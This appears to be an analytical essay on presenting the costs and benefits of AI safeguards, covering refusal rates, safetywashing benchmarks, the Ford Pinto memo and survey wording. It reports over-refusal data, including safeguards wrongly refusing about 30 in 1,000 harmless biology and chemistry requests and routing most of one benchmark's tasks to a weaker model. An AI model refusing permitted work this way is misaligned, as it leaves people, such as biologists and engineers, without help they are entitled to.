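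> Our new safeguards wrongly refuse about 1 in every 1,000 harmless requests (range 0.7 to 1.3). The old ones refused about 2 in 1,000 (range 1.6 to 2.4). We have not improved on harmless questions about biology and chemistry, and still refuse about 30 in 1,000 of them. The safeguards exist to stop people getting help with weapons and cyberattacks. Testers made 500 requests for such help, and the model helped with 10, the same number as with the old safeguards. Without safeguards it helped with 300.

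This is five times as long as a headline should be, but "from 2 to 1 in 1,000" would fit in one. Readers can see who bears the loss from the sentence on biology and chemistry. The last two sentences explain what readers get in return, and that the company didn't reduce refusals by letting more dangerous requests through. The ranges account only for chance error, so they would be too narrow if the staff who chose the 50,000 requests had left out the awkward ones.

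A facts box for the same imaginary model would compare it with and without its safeguards.

| Model X, tested November 2026 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What the safeguards prevent** | | |
| Dangerous requests it helps with, out of 500 | 300 | 10 |
| **What they cost you** | | |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same, for biology and chemistry | 1 | 30 |
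| Office tasks it fails, out of 100 | 20 | 21 |
| Usual wait for an answer | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| **What we don't know** | Whether attackers more skilled than our testers would succeed more often | |
| **Who did the tests** | Company staff; an outside laboratory repeated the first two rows | |

An AI company can choose its own measures of success more freely than a drug company, because a regulator reviews the drug company's trials. A drug also stays the same after its facts box is printed, while an AI company can adjust a classifier overnight. An AI facts box would therefore need a date, a fixed set of tests that companies don't choose, and an update whenever the safeguards change. It also can't cover a safeguard that the company hides from users, as Anthropic at first did with one of the safeguards on Fable 5.

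### Convenient baselines and averages

A percentage improvement depends on the starting point, which a company can choose. Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by 85 percent, which was a large improvement, but it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. If it had launched with a looser classifier, the percentage cut would have been smaller for the same final product.

It can also be unclear what a percentage is a percentage of, as with Anthropic's 12 percent of research computing. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that training chatbots to sound warmer makes them "up to 30% less accurate". For a chatbot that was right 80 percent of the time, that could mean a drop to 56 percent or, if the figure is in percentage points, to 50 percent. The phrase "up to" also means that the figure describes only the worst case.

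An average can hide how much the worst-affected people lose. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), safeguards sent some tasks to a weaker model. Counting these fallbacks as failures barely changed the model's overall index, from 67.87 to 66.85 percent, much as it had for Fable 5. On SRE Bench, which tests keeping online services running, the safeguards sent 195 of 262 tasks to a weaker model, and counting those as failures cut the score from 22.90 to 10.69 percent.

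Mercor measured an equally uneven drop in software engineering scores when Fable 5 returned. The model's score for connecting software systems fell from 61.33 to 59.33 percent, while its score for diagnosing faults from the data that running software produces fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. Professional-services scores held steady, so "little change for most customers" could have been true, but that statement would have been useless to an engineer trying to find out why a website is down.

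### Safetywashing

A company can also present a more capable model as a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen ordinary ability tests and captured as much of the variation between models as a single number can. They then ranked the models by that score and by each of many safety tests, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

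| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

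For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. So a company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, then announce progress on honesty. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of a related mistake. They say it used part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part only to check ordinary question answering.

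A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. But it's misleading to credit safety work for the improvement. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing each safety test's correlation with capability. A company could also compare its new model with an equally capable one that lacks the safety work.

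*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents and found that models with similar ability scores differed in safety, depending partly on which company made them. One correlation between capability and safety was −0.45 among the first 21 models and +0.07 among 19 new ones. A correlation can therefore go out of date or depend on which models the researchers included.

The safety tests have other weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 percent of the tests it reviewed use a single isolated exchange, although people now give agents long tasks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) warns that one overall safety score can't support claims about its components. Anyone who reads that a model is "20 percent safer" should want to know which danger the test covered.

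### Blaming the alignment tax for complaints about Claude

Cost figures can mislead even when the company isn't trying to impress anyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' citizenship, so it switched both off for everyone. Subscribers then complained of more factual errors, refusals and hedged answers. Two days after the order, Tech Times' *Claude Accuracy Degradation After Fable Ban Has a Name* (2026) attributed these complaints to the alignment tax.

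The article's evidence was user complaints and published research that had found losses of accuracy after safety training. It included no test comparing any Claude model before and after June 12. It also acknowledged that nobody had confirmed whether Anthropic had added safety constraints to the models that were still available. The alignment tax can't explain a sudden change unless new safety training or safeguards were added.

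A simpler explanation is that people who had been using Fable 5 were now using a weaker model, and would have noticed worse answers even if Anthropic had changed nothing else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, had also reported a wave of complaints about Claude in April, before Fable 5 was released. Anyone with saved results from early June could have checked whether Opus 4.8 had changed by asking it the same questions again. Tech Times might have turned out to be right, but a finding that safety training can reduce accuracy doesn't show that it did so that weekend.

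### The Ford Pinto memo

Many people misremember the best-known example of a company pricing safety. In the popular version, Ford calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind.

Two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote the memo behind this story in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale. Ford sent it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, and it wasn't about the Pinto or rear-end collisions.

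| | Number | Value of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a road death cost society. In 1977 Mark Dowie's Mother Jones article *Pinto Madness* made the memo famous as Ford's reason for not repairing the Pinto. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991).

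The correction doesn't clear Ford. In a 1978 trial over a Pinto fire, the jury heard other evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and that fixes were cheap. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars that year.

The memo's conclusion also depended on the dollar value it assigned to a life. The US Department of Transportation now values a life at $14.2 million, or about $1.8 million in 1972 dollars. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths would have been worth more than twice what the rule cost.

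The public reacted to the price itself, and few readers learned who had set it or what the memo was for. In 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found in experiments that mock jurors punished a company more heavily if it had weighed costs against lives before an accident. Such reactions encourage companies to leave the calculation out of their files, although a decision made without one still implies some value for safety. An AI company that publishes a cost-benefit estimate should expect people to read the table without the surrounding text. The table should therefore show the number of people at risk next to the dollar amounts, and include the source of any price per life and the decision the estimate was meant to inform.

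### Whether to call it a tax

People who object to the term "alignment tax" argue that it assumes a loss. Large models in Anthropic's early experiments did as well or better after alignment training, and customers preferred InstructGPT to the raw model. Berg and colleagues at the company AE Studio argue in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that some alignment methods can improve capability. The term also leaves out the benefits of alignment.

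There is good evidence that the label can change people's choices. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, offered 898 Americans pairs of otherwise identical products, one of which included a charge for its carbon emissions. Some people saw the charge called a tax, and others saw it called an offset. Republicans and independents were less willing to choose the product with the charge when it was called a tax, while the label made no difference to Democrats. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that the term "alignment tax" could put some people off before they hear the amount.

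There are also reasons to keep the term "alignment tax". The word "tax" makes clear that there is a cost, and the usual replacements are biased too. "Safety investment" implies a return, which nobody has shown for every safeguard. Taxes also pay for things people want, and by the usual definition the alignment tax can be zero or negative. Researchers have used the term for years, so dropping it would make their work harder to find.

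The term does little harm in a technical paper that defines it. In a public statement, "what the safeguards cost" is better because it encourages people to ask what the safeguards achieve and doesn't suggest that a government is collecting the money.

### What people say they would accept

In surveys, large majorities favour AI safety, even when the question mentions slower progress. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data protection rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if it meant fewer such rules. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 chose stricter rules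 even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China.

Wording still affects how much support a survey finds. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, in which 8 percent chose no regulation. The question gave a vivid benefit of the standards, preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, but no cost, and it described the alternative as leaving users responsible for any illegal activity. When the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful AI, support for standards fell to 66 percent.

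Other polls don't test a trade-off. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey, but someone can think AI is moving too fast without being willing to give anything up to slow it down.

Percentages can also make people's answers to hard trade-offs look more settled than they are. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), US adults made each choice between competing values for AI twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. Among the 1,649 people whose answers the researchers kept, about one choice in five changed with the order. The researchers think this reflects indifference more than carelessness, because people took longer over those choices.

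None of these questions includes a price. The closest comes from Quinnipiac (2026), which asked Americans who should read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person. About 81 percent wanted both a person and the AI, and 3 percent wanted the AI alone. Using both would presumably cost more, but Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents that, and people often accept an expense more readily when they don't see how much it is.

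A better survey would name a dollar amount. Under the earlier assumptions about Anthropic's costs, its present classifiers would account for about 5 cents of a $20 monthly subscription, and its older ones for about $1.10. Pollsters could ask whether people would pay each amount for a stated reduction in successful attacks, and whether they would accept one more wrongly refused request in every 1,000. They should ask biologists separately, since a biologist might have 30 more requests in every 1,000 wrongly refused.
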